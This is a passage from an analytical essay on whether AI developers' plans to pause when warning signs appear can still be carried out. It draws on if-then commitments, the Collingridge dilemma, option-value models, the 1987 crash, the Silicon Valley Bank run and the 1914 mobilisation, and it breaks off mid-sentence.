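# Whether the option to change course survives until warning signs arrive

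## Plans that wait for evidence before stopping

Many proposals for developing artificial intelligence (AI) safely follow the same sequence. Developers keep building more capable systems, they and others watch for evidence of danger, and they stop or reverse if the evidence comes. Such a plan needs warning signs, meaning evidence of danger that arrives before the worst harm and could justify a change of course. When those signs arrive, it must also still be possible to stop, slow or undo whatever has proved dangerous without unacceptable losses. The people who make such a plan usually have this option at the time, and it is natural for them to assume that they will keep it. Whether they will keep it is a separate question from how dangerous AI is, so people who disagree about the danger can still examine the first question together.

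Some people who take the danger seriously also favour waiting for more evidence. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that there was a decent chance that much stronger action on AI would eventually be right, but that this depended on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" than existed at the time. He added that regulations often backfire, especially when the technology changes quickly. Yet he also warned in the essay, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, that superhuman AI could do civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened soon.

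### If-then commitments

The most developed version of the plan is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated protective step, such as a pause, if a stated danger appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped work out the idea in 2023, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In his version, the developer promises to have protections Y in place if an AI model has capability X, and to delay releasing or developing the model if the protections are not ready. Karnofsky calls capability X a "tripwire". The trigger is the observation that should put the promise into effect.

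The primer's main example is a future model that could advise people without relevant expertise so well that they would have a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The developer promises to offer such a model only in ways that would reliably stop even a determined user from getting that advice. It also promises to store the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy, so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both must not release the model, or even keep it, until it can.

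Karnofsky noted that in practice this probably means pausing development earlier, when there are signs that the trigger is near. A similar margin is needed in testing, because nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which novices would try to build real weapons. Evaluators rely instead on easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, so the commitment can leave a buffer by taking effect as soon as a model passes.

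Waiting for a trigger is appealing because people will know more later, and because stopping early forgoes benefits that may turn out to have carried no great risk. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets a high bar for triggers on these grounds. The expected damage that protections prevent should outweigh their downsides, including any delay to AI's beneficial uses. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. Some dangers don't meet the bar because society can learn from the first small incidents. If AI made fraud much easier, for example, early losses might push banks to improve their detection before the damage grew very large.

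People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can also support the same if-then commitment. Those who expect the capability soon expect the commitment to take effect soon, while those who expect it late, or not at all, think the commitment will require little beyond the testing. AI companies have published such commitments since late 2023. Karnofsky did not think voluntary commitments could keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run. He expected that regulation, and probably international coordination, would have to back them.

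### The dilemma of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the science with more than 100 contributing experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the same problem for technology in general and called it the dilemma of control. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know they are coming and be able to change the technology. Early on, people can change it but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

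*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. By the end of the century these effects were obvious, but the car had become very hard to change. Collingridge argued that this happens because developed technologies depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. A country that wants to do without cars has to think about its roads, its fuel supply and the suburbs built on the assumption that everyone would drive.

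*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic and social life, so closer study early on cannot fully reveal them. This is a problem for any plan that waits for evidence before stopping, because the same process that produces the evidence also makes the technology hard to remove.

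Collingridge had little hope for better forecasting and proposed that people favour decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct when people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can repair quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling list several ways to achieve this, including keeping several technical options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing how entrenched it becomes. A system of many small units is easier to redirect than one that depends on a few very large units with specialised, expensive infrastructure.

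Flexibility costs money, however, and Croy's main objection was that Collingridge gave no way of deciding how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. The unforeseen mistakes might also turn out to be trivial or rare. And when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a faster and less flexible course may be the reasonable one. Croy concluded that developers should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue, and that the case for flexibility gets stronger as experience makes it easier to predict how severe the dangers will be. This is a good objection to flexibility as a universal rule, but it is weaker where people can already name the dangers they fear, as Karnofsky did with weapons advice.

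Collingridge's remedy is to find mistakes quickly and keep them easy to correct. An if-then commitment helps with finding mistakes, because it gives developers a reason to build tests that would reveal them, but it does not make stopping any easier once a mistake is found.

### Why an irreversible step costs more than its expected harm

Economists had worked out a more exact form of the argument in two 1974 papers about land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* showed that uncertainty about environmental costs justifies more caution towards activities that cause irreversible damage. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

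Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest model. In the first of two periods, a landowner chooses whether to develop a piece of land permanently or leave it alone. At the start of the second, the owner learns P, the land's future value if preserved, and D, its future value if developed. An owner who has left the land alone can then choose the better use, so the owner's expected value before learning P and D is E[max(P, D)], the average of the better of the two. Many cost-benefit studies instead replace the uncertain values with their averages at the outset, which gives max(E[P], E[D]), the better of the two averages. By Jensen's inequality, the first quantity is never smaller than the second. The difference is the option value, which the environmental literature also calls quasi-option value.

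Suppose, for example, that a piece of forested land will be worth 60 as farmland in the second period, and that the forest will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. The forest's average value is 50, so an analyst who works with averages expects to farm and values the future at 60. But an owner who waits will keep the forest if it proves to be worth 100 and clear it otherwise, which gives an average of 80. The option value is the difference, 20. If clearing the forest today would bring in an extra 15 during the first period, clearing now is worth 75 in total. The analyst recommends clearing because he values waiting at only 60, while an owner who allows for learning values it at 80 and waits.

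Besides its expected harm, an irreversible step removes the ability to respond to what one learns later. That ability has some value even to a person who does not mind risk. Henry proved that decision makers who replace uncertain values with averages take irreversible steps too often.

Waiting has option value only if new information will arrive and the decision-maker can still act on it, as Fisher stressed. Option value doesn't always favour holding back. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate change, where it may be impossible to recover the money spent on cutting emissions or to reverse the warming that builds up while governments wait. Similarly, an AI developer may lose ground it cannot regain if it stops, or create something it cannot take back if it continues. The size of the effect also varies. In a study of Costa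 Rican forests that the OECD cites, option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

### When the plan pays

The same reasoning gives a test for the plan to go ahead and stop if warning signs come. Take a technology with a 0.8 chance of being safe and a 0.2 chance of being dangerous. Not proceeding is worth 0. Proceeding gains 10 if the technology is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, except that stopping in time limits the loss to 5. Let q be the probability that the exit survives the bad news, so that the developer can still stop once it learns that the technology is dangerous. The plan is then worth

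0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × [5q + 100(1 − q)] = 8 − 0.2[5q + 100(1 − q)] = −12 + 19q

The plan is worth 7 if exit is certain and −12 if it is impossible. It breaks even when q, the probability that exit is possible, is 12/19, or about 0.63. Two people who agree about the technology's benefits and the chance of danger could still disagree about whether to proceed because they disagree about q.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If the loss in the dangerous case were 1,000 instead of 100, q would have to exceed about 0.96. With the original losses, proceeding would be worthwhile even without an exit if the chance of danger were below one in eleven. If the chance were above two in three, proceeding would not be worthwhile even with a perfect exit. Between those values, the choice depends on how reliable the exit is.

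In the formula, q should be the chance that a shutdown succeeds when the technology is dangerous, because a safe technology doesn't need to be shut down. It is easy to use the overall success rate by mistake, and that rate can be much higher. Suppose the technology has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that shutdown always succeeds in the safe case but only half the time in the dangerous one. The overall success rate, which is what a track record would show, is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Setting q at 0.9 makes the plan worth 5.1, but the correct value of 0.5 makes it worth −2.5.

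Oswald-Drummond (2023) made the same point about a much larger subject in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, posted on the discussion site Effective Altruism Forum. The post considered whether uncertainty about humanity's future is a reason to prevent human extinction. One argument that it is a reason is that if humanity survives, people can learn more and still choose to end civilisation if the future looks terrible, whereas extinction cannot be reversed. Oswald-Drummond replied that this choice will be missing in the worst futures, those with suffering on an enormous scale, because their inhabitants are unlikely to be able or willing to reflect carefully and agree to stop. If they were, their world would probably not have become so bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, had already made a similar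 argument about a future choice not to colonise space. Oswald-Drummond did not recommend raising the risk of extinction, but concluded that some effort should go into preventing the worst outcomes in advance.

One reader asked for a different title, worried that people would remember the post as an attack on preserving options in general. The same caution applies to AI, where the post's argument raises the possibility that q is low in exactly the case that matters. The post's reason is that indifferent or malicious agents would control the worst futures, which may have little to do with a company that finds a dangerous capability in its newest model. For such a company, the link between danger and losing the option to stop needs its own explanation. The link might even be reversed, since a frightening accident could make people more willing to stop.

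### How people lose the option

The option to stop may disappear because other people use it first. Someone who decides to sell a house after half the street has put theirs on the market may find no buyer at a tolerable price, even though the house was easy to sell a month earlier. The owner did nothing to cause this, and the house itself has not changed.

Prior commitments can also remove the option to change course. A company may have signed contracts, borrowed against future income or placed orders that take years to fill. By the time warning signs arrive, stopping means defaulting on people who have made their own plans. Long lead times make this worse because the company must commit well before the evidence arrives. Collingridge identified lead times among the causes of inflexibility in mature technologies, along with competition, scale and entrenched positions.

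When people depend on a technology, they can still stop using it, but stopping does serious harm of its own. A hospital that has organised its work around a piece of software can switch it off in a second, but it may be unable to bear the switching costs, meaning the time, money and lost output involved in replacing it. These costs tend to grow unnoticed while a technology is working well, as staff forget the old methods and suppliers of alternatives go out of business.

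The remaining case is physical irreversibility, in which no feasible effort will restore what people have lost. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, pointed out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A loss can also be partly reversed, as when a cleared forest grows back looking much as it did but with a different ecology. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, another forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far people could undo them. By that measure, publishing a powerful model's weights is close to irreversible. As Karnofsky noted, anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

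In all four cases, the developer loses the option to stop. A developer may also keep the option but not use it, because the evidence is ambiguous, the people who must decide would lose money by stopping, or someone has quietly redefined the trigger. In the worked example, this has the same consequence as losing the option. If the option survives with probability 0.9 but the developer would then use it only 60 percent of the time, the chance of stopping is 0.54, and the plan loses money.

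Being unable to stop and being unwilling to stop need different remedies. Cash reserves, spare suppliers and old skills keep stopping possible, but they do not make an unwilling person stop. A binding rule or an outside authority can overcome that unwillingness, but does not help if there is no buyer or no replacement for the hospital's software. It can be hard to tell afterward which problem was present, because people who did not want to stop have good reason to say that they could not.

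### Competing and reinforcing exits

How easily one person can leave often depends on how many others are leaving. Competing exits get harder for each actor as more actors use them. For example, a driver who leaves a stadium car park at half-time avoids the queue that forms at the final whistle, because the gate lets out only a fixed number of cars a minute. Reinforcing exits get easier for each actor as more actors use them. Someone who quits a messaging app on their own loses touch with friends, but loses little if the whole group moves to another app together.

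People ordinarily change their minds one at a time, for private reasons, so most experience of leaving comes from people who left more or less alone. A warning sign that everyone can see changes many minds at once. Demand for a competing exit then jumps while its capacity stays the same, so estimates of q based on past experience are too high. If the exit works nine times in ten for someone leaving alone and half the time in a crowd, a shared warning moves the plan in the worked example from 5.1 to −2.5. Competing exits also give people a reason to leave before the evidence is good. A driver who expects a rush at the final whistle leaves ten minutes early, and if enough drivers do the same, the rush also starts ten minutes early.

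At a reinforcing exit, by contrast, experience makes leaving look harder than it would be if others left too. Each actor stays largely because it expects to fall behind, or lose touch with, those who remain, and this disadvantage shrinks as others leave. A company that could not stop while its rivals continued might be able to if they stopped as well. Its refusals in ordinary times are therefore a poor guide to what it could do after a warning that it and its rivals all took seriously.

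When people change their minds at the same time, it helps only if they find out about each other. Ten friends may all want to leave the app but stay because none of them knows the others want to go. Among AI developers, trust matters as well as knowledge. Karnofsky suggested that early if-then commitments could contain an "escape clause", which would release a developer from its promise if someone not following such commitments came close to building more capable models. The clause would protect careful developers from losing their lead to careless ones, but a single holdout with a strong enough model could release all the others from their promises.

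A decision to halt can depend on both kinds of exit. If all the leading AI companies halted together, each would lose less ground to its rivals than if it halted alone, but they might also all be trying to sell spare computing capacity or renegotiate their debts at the same time.

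## Liquidity crises: the 1987 crash and the run on Silicon Valley Bank

On an ordinary day an investor can sell shares within seconds, and a bank's customer can withdraw money on demand. Both rely on liquidity, which is how easily people can turn what they own into cash without a large loss. People who sell or withdraw compete for the available cash, so a market or bank that easily serves the few who leave on a normal day may fail when thousands leave at once. In October 1987, large American investors who had counted on being able to sell their shares tried to do so within hours of one another. In March 2023, large depositors at Silicon Valley Bank who had counted on being able to withdraw their money did the same. Official inquiries later reconstructed both episodes in detail, so it is possible to compare what people had planned with what they managed to do.

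### Portfolio insurance

In the 1980s many American pension funds wanted stock market returns without the risk of a large loss. A put option offers this by letting its holder sell at a fixed price, however far the market has fallen. But funds often could not find a put with the price and duration they wanted. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, two finance professors at Berkeley, devised a way to imitate one through trading. Rubinstein (1985), in *Alternative Paths to Portfolio Insurance*, compared the result to owning a portfolio together with an insurance policy that covers losses until a chosen date.

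The method comes from the theory of option pricing, which shows that a changing mix of shares and cash can produce the same payoffs as an option. The investor must sell shares as the price falls and buy more as it rises. Grossman (1987), in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, gives a small example. A share costs $10, and its price rises or falls by 10 percent in each of two periods. Cash earns no interest. An investor with $1,000 wants to end with at least $900, so she buys 68.97 shares for about $690 and keeps the other $310 in cash. If the price falls to $9, she sells half the shares. If it rises to $11, she spends all the cash on more shares.

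| Path of the share price | Shares held after the first move | Final value of the portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $11, $12.10 | 97.18 | $1,176 |
| $10, $11, $9.90 | 97.18 | $962 |
| $10, $9, $9.90 | 34.48 | $962 |
| $10, $9, $8.10 | 34.48 | $900 |

An investor who could buy a real put would get the same final values by spending about $972 on 97.18 shares and about $28 on the right to sell them all for $900. If the shares ended at $8.10, the put's seller would have to pay the investor $113. The imitation has no such seller, so the investor relies on somebody buying 34.48 shares at $9 when the rule requires the sale. If the price drops from $10 straight to $8.10 with no trades in between, the investor still owns 68.97 shares, and the portfolio is worth only $869. In *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, written after the crash, Rubinstein (1988) named continuous prices and low transaction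 costs as two preconditions of every such programme.

Most portfolio insurers sold stock index futures instead of shares. These contracts follow the price of a whole index, so selling them offsets losses on the shares a fund still owns. At the time, it was also quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares. The insurers knew that selling huge amounts of stock quickly would push its price down, but they came to believe that the futures market had a separate supply of buyers. The two markets were closely linked, because when futures became cheap, traders called index arbitrageurs bought them and sold the corresponding shares, which brought the selling back to the stock exchange.

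### October 1987

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash under the banker Nicholas Brady, reported that portfolio insurance had grown more than fourfold during 1987 and covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares by the time of the crash. Pension managers who adopted it typically also put more of their funds into shares, because they expected to be able to sell quickly if the market fell. This increased the amount they would later have to sell.

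Prices began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after news of an unexpectedly large trade deficit and of a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10 percent. Under a typical insurance model, a fall of that size required selling more than 20 percent of the portfolio. Even on the lowest estimate of the sums insured, that meant at least $12 billion of sales. The insurers had sold less than $4 billion, which left them with at least $8 billion of overdue sales on Monday morning. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70 percent of the shares it still held.

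Other traders knew roughly how the insurers' rules worked and could tell that the insurers had fallen behind, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. Some American fund managers sold in London on Monday morning to get ahead of the selling they expected when New York opened.

On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. On the worst day of the 1929 crash it had fallen 12.8 percent. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of stock, over 40 percent of the day's futures volume excluding market makers, who trade continually on their own account. On the New York Stock Exchange, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of the almost $21 billion of shares sold that day. The task force described the insurers' sales that day as a small fraction of what their formulas required. It estimated that the formulas required sales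 of $20 billion to $30 billion over the few days of the crash.

Buyers had far too little money ready. When Monday began, the exchange's specialists, dealers with a duty to keep trading orderly, could together buy at most about $3 billion of shares. Bargain hunters might have stepped in, but they needed time to gather information before buying. Fear of being unable to sell made matters worse. The last 100 points of a slide around midday came after reports began to spread that the exchange might shut.

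Later in the day the link between the two markets failed. The stock exchange's electronic order system had backed up, and arbitrageurs who could no longer rely on it to sell shares stopped buying futures. Futures then fell much further than shares, ending the day down 29 percent. Potential buyers of shares took the low futures price as a sign of further falls. Many insurers were authorized to sell only futures, so they kept selling them at a steep discount.

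The task force wrote that the ease of trading in normal times had given investors an "illusion of liquidity". If only one fund had followed the insurers' rule, it would have been right to expect easy trading, since $10 million of trading was enough to make an investor count as active on a normal day, and the market absorbed such trades easily. Investors were wrong to expect this when funds with $60 billion or more were following similar rules.

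### A plan to sell that nobody could see

Grossman, an economist at Princeton, had described this danger in August 1987, two months before the crash, in a paper that a journal published in 1988. He asked what happens when investors replace an actual option with a plan to trade.

When investors buy real puts, they push up the price of puts. A high price shows everyone that many people want to get out of shares if the market falls, and it discourages some investors from buying protection. The price can't stay too low for long, because anyone planning to imitate a put would then find it cheaper to buy a real one, and those purchases would push the price back up.

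Investors who might buy shares in a fall can also use a high put price as a sign to expect large swings, and so good profits for anyone with cash ready. They need to know this well in advance because a pension fund that has put its money into mortgages, for example, cannot sell them at short notice to buy cheap shares. When these investors set money aside, their buying limits the fall.

A private plan to sell later has no such effect, because nothing happens in the market when an investor adopts it. Potential buyers can't tell how many such plans exist, so they don't know how much money to keep ready. Grossman imagined that half the time nobody uses portfolio insurance and half the time most investors do. Buyers who don't know which situation they are in set aside an average amount. That money sits idle when nobody is insured, but it is too little when most investors are, so the price has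 to fall much further before it attracts enough buyers. The insured investors don't know how many others have the same plan either, though their own protection depends on it, and if enough do, the plan may be impossible to carry out.

Some insurers had noticed the problem. Leland and Rubinstein's firm used "sunshine trading", in which its broker announced large orders in advance so that buyers had time to bring money to the market. Exchange rules against arranging trades beforehand limited what the broker could announce. Grossman suggested that exchanges add up the orders investors intended to place at lower prices and publish the totals. He said he was not claiming that portfolio insurance had already made prices more volatile.

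*Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987* (Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer, 1992) uses a similar idea to explain the crash itself. Portfolio insurers buy as prices rise, and investors who underestimated the amount of insurance took those purchases as a sign that somebody had good news. When they learned how much insurance there was, they realised their mistake and prices fell.

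Traders had talked before the crash about the danger that the insurers' selling would set off a collapse, and by Friday 16 October some of them knew enough about the insurers' plans to sell ahead of it. This complicates a simple version of Grossman's argument but fits his point about timing. Someone who learns on a Friday that a huge sale is coming on Monday can easily sell, but raising billions of dollars to buy takes longer. Late information about other people's plans can therefore add to the selling.

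### The dispute over the cause

Economists still disagree about how far portfolio insurance caused the crash. The most serious objection to blaming it is that markets with little or no portfolio insurance also collapsed. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 national markets over the month and found that 19 fell by more than 20 percent. Measured in local currency, the American fall was the fifth smallest. Several Asian markets dropped sharply on 19 October before New York opened. Countries with computer-directed trading tended to have smaller falls than those without it. The best predictor of how far a country's market fell was how strongly it had responded to world market movements in earlier years.

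Roll's evidence makes it hard to believe that American portfolio insurers alone caused a worldwide crash. It doesn't rule out that they contributed, because a market's usual response to world prices doesn't show what moved those prices. The Asian markets that fell on Monday opened after New York's 108-point fall on Friday, then the largest one-day point fall on record.

The portfolio insurers' sales also seem too small to explain the crash. Leland and Rubinstein pointed out in *Comments on the Market Crash*, six months after the event, that these sales came to about one share in every 500 on 19 October. In a standard model, buyers would absorb such a sale after a tiny fall in price. Rubinstein had earlier estimated that portfolio insurance accounted for perhaps 12 percent of that day's change in net sold positions, and thought it unlikely to have been a substantial cause. Both men had an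 obvious interest in the answer, but anyone who blamed portfolio insurance still had to explain how such small sales could have had so large an effect.

Leland himself helped to supply one in *Market Liquidity, Hedging and Crashes* (1990), written with Gennotte. The paper models investors who use prices to judge what shares are worth. A lower price makes shares a better bargain, as in a standard model, but it also suggests to these investors that other people know something bad. If they mistake mechanical selling for selling by people with bad news, they lower their estimates and stop buying, and a fairly small amount of selling can then cause a sudden collapse.

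The model is a better answer to the objection about size than to Roll's. In the model, a fall can spread abroad because foreign investors can also misread a drop in American prices, but this doesn't establish that it happened that way.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far the insurers' sales should have lowered prices. They used about 400,000 large orders in individual American shares between 2001 and 2005 to measure how much a sale of a given size moves a price. To apply those results to the whole market, they adjusted for the speed of trading, arguing that one day of trading in index futures is equivalent to about 225 days in an ordinary share. Selling 5 percent of a day's volume in futures is then like selling 5 percent of a share's volume every day for 225 days. They estimated a fall of about 17 percent, compared with 0.63 percent by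 the conventional method and an actual fall, by their measure, of 32 percent. They suggested that the speed of the selling and the breakdowns in trading could explain some of the gap between their estimate and the actual fall.

Portfolio insurance probably made the American crash deeper and faster, without being its only cause or fully explaining the falls abroad. Wigmore (1998), in *Revisiting the October 1987 Crash*, blamed panic selling by the public, foreigners and institutions, but agreed that the insurers had overwhelmed the specialists. Whatever started the fall, the insurers could not sell as much as their plans required at the prices those plans assumed. Most programmes kept their clients above the promised minimum, as Rubinstein reported, but many performed worse than expected.

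### A bank run in numbers

In a falling market, later sellers get lower prices, but a bank pays every depositor in full until it runs out of money. The whole loss therefore falls on those at the back of the queue. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained the consequences in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), which later earned them a share of the Nobel prize in economics.

Suppose 100 people have each deposited $1 with a bank. The bank has lent the money out, and its loans will be worth $100 if it holds them until borrowers repay, but only $60 if it has to sell them immediately. If depositors leave their money in until the loans are repaid, the bank can pay everyone. If all 100 ask for their money today, the bank sells everything, pays the first 60 in full and has nothing for the last 40.

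A depositor who doesn't need the money yet can safely wait if the others stay, and in the original model the bank pays patient depositors a little extra. If the others run, a depositor who waits gets nothing, while one who joins the queue at a random place has a 60 percent chance of full payment. It is therefore sensible to do what the others do. Either outcome can sustain itself, and the bank's loans are equally sound in both.

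Even a partial run can hurt the depositors who stay. To pay the first 30 people, the bank must sell half its loans, which leaves loans worth 50 for the remaining 70 depositors, or about 0.71 for each unit they are owed. Each withdrawal gives the others a better reason to leave, so a depositor who is confident that the bank is sound may still run if they expect others to.

### Silicon Valley Bank

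Silicon Valley Bank, in California, served technology companies and the venture capital firms that invested in them. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, published a review of its own supervision of the bank in April 2023. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers raised money, and it invested much of their deposits in long-term government-backed bonds. These were very unlikely to default, but their market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bonds it intended to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than the value recorded in its accounts, and its shareholders' equity was only about $16 billion.

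A bank with patient depositors might have waited for the bonds to mature, but Silicon Valley Bank's depositors had strong reasons to watch each other. Federal insurance covered only $250,000 per customer, and about 94 percent of the bank's deposits were above that limit. Many customers also shared the same investors, who could advise dozens of companies at once.

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. The announcement was supposed to reassure people, but customers withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday, and the bank's managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on Friday. Together, these withdrawals would have come to about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning. The Federal Reserve's review contrasted this run with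 the one on Washington Mutual, whose customers withdrew about $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

Silicon Valley Bank had an emergency source of cash but could not use it in time. The Federal Reserve lends to banks against bonds and other collateral, but a bank has to place the collateral with it first. Silicon Valley Bank had placed little there, had not tested the arrangement the year before, and could not transfer enough bonds overnight.

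Silicon Valley Bank had real losses, so the run on it was not a pure case of the Diamond–Dybvig model. The bank could have held its bonds until they paid in full, but in the meantime it would have had to pay depositors more interest than the bonds earned. Some depositors may have withdrawn their money because they thought the bank was insolvent, and others because they expected everyone else to withdraw. The two motives are hard to separate, and the losses help explain why so many depositors withdrew on the same day.

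### How outsiders reopened the exits

A central bank can act as a backstop, an outside party that keeps an exit open when everyone wants to leave. In the Diamond–Dybvig example, the central bank could lend the bank 100 against its loans. The bank would then pay every depositor who wanted to leave, keep its loans until borrowers repaid them, and return the 100. The central bank would lose nothing because, unlike the depositors, it could wait. But if the loans were worth only 80 even when held to maturity, it would lose 20. Collateral would be even harder to value if its worth depended on a business continuing to grow, as with some AI companies' debts.

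In 1987 the Federal Reserve used this power to keep credit flowing to the brokers and dealers who kept the market working. The crash had forced them to find about $3 billion on Monday as security for futures and options contracts, and banks were becoming reluctant to lend to them. At 8:15 on Tuesday morning the Federal Reserve declared its "readiness to serve as a source of liquidity". The task force thought there had been a real possibility of far worse consequences without it. The Federal Reserve did not buy the shares that the insurers wanted to sell. Much of the support for share prices on Tuesday came from large companies, which promised to buy back their own shares. By evening they had announced more than $6 billion of purchases, and the Dow closed 102 points up.

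Trading halts worked differently, since they stopped investors from selling for a while to give buyers time to arrive. At 12:15 on Tuesday the futures exchange in Chicago suspended trading, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. It lost almost 100 of those points in the half hour after futures reopened. The task force recommended planned halts, or "circuit breakers", across all the linked markets. It acknowledged that they would trap some investors, but argued that jammed computers and unanswered telephones had already done so in October, in a less orderly way. The prospect of a halt could also speed up selling, as reports of a possible closure seem to have done on Monday. Publishing the rules in advance leaves less room for such rumours, though people may still rush to sell as the market nears the level that triggers a halt.

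If a guarantee assures the depositors in the example that they will be paid in full whatever happens, they have no reason to queue, and the guarantor of a sound bank never has to pay. On Sunday 12 March 2023 the American authorities announced that they would protect all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, including those above the insurance limit, and at Signature Bank, which regulators had closed that day. Customers had access to their money on Monday. The Federal Reserve also began offering banks loans of up to a year against government-backed bonds, and valued the bonds at face value instead of their lower market price. This let other banks raise cash without having to sell bonds at a loss, which Silicon Valley Bank had done.

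The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American deposits, estimated in November 2023 that protecting the uninsured depositors of the two banks had cost about $16.3 billion. It recovered the money through a special charge, mainly on larger banks. The new loans reached about $168 billion in January 2024. By then some banks were borrowing at a lower rate than the Federal Reserve paid on the money they kept with it, so they could profit by depositing the borrowed money back there. The Federal Reserve raised the rate on new loans to stop this. The 1987 rescue had a less visible drawback, because supplying credit to calm the markets limited what the Federal Reserve could do about its other economic goals.

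The standard objection to rescues is that they encourage people to take more risk. The task force warned in 1988 that traders might do this if they expected the Federal Reserve to save them. The pension managers who bought more shares because they thought they had insurance show how this can happen, although their supposed protection came from a trading rule, not a public promise of help. The objection also applies to Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, who received free protection for money they had left uninsured.

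The authorities did not protect Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders or some of its bondholders, and they removed its senior managers, so the people with the most control over its risks still lost money or their jobs. Most of the deposits were uninsured, but the prospect of losing them did not make customers question the bonds the bank held early enough to change its behaviour. When customers did react, they caused a run. A guarantee announced before March 2023 would probably have prevented that run, but it would also have given depositors even less reason to ask what the bank was doing with their money.

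## July 1914: mobilisation plans that were hard to stop

In the last week of July 1914, Europe's great powers began preparing their armies for war, and within days some of their leaders tried to stop. The Tsar of Russia cancelled an order to mobilise his whole army, then gave it again the next day. The German Kaiser asked to send his army east instead of west, and his senior general told him it was impossible. No authority stood above the governments of 1914, whereas in the financial crises of 1987 and 2023 a central bank outside the panic could lend to those caught in it. Each government in 1914 thought it could stop safely only if its rivals stopped too, and each had committed itself to war plans that seemed to become less effective with every day of delay.

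### From the ultimatum to the declarations of war

On 28 June 1914 an assassin in Sarajevo killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed neighbouring Serbia, and in early July its ally Germany promised to support whatever it decided to do. Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. A war over Serbia could therefore bring in Russia, then Germany, then France. Britain was on friendly terms with France and Russia but had not promised to fight for them.

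| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum. |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts most of it but refuses to let Austrian officials take part in the murder investigation. Austria-Hungary treats this as a rejection. |
| 25–26 July | Russia secretly orders preliminary military measures. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Russia mobilises against Austria-Hungary. The Tsar also approves general mobilisation, which would include the German frontier, and cancels it the same evening. |
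| 30 July | The Tsar orders general mobilisation again. |
| 31 July | Germany demands that Russia stop. |
| 1 August | Germany mobilises and declares war on Russia. France mobilises. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium, and Britain enters the war. |

### Why a few days seemed to matter

In peacetime the continental armies kept only part of their strength in uniform. To mobilise, a government called up its reservists, equipped them and moved them to the frontier by rail, which could multiply the size of the army in two weeks. Ham's *War by train timetable* gives the planners' estimate that the German army alone would need 20,800 trains. These trains had to share lines, bridges and unloading stations, so staff officers worked out the timetables long in advance. An officer who redirected some trains would hold up others behind them, and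 soldiers could arrive in one place while their food and ammunition went to another.

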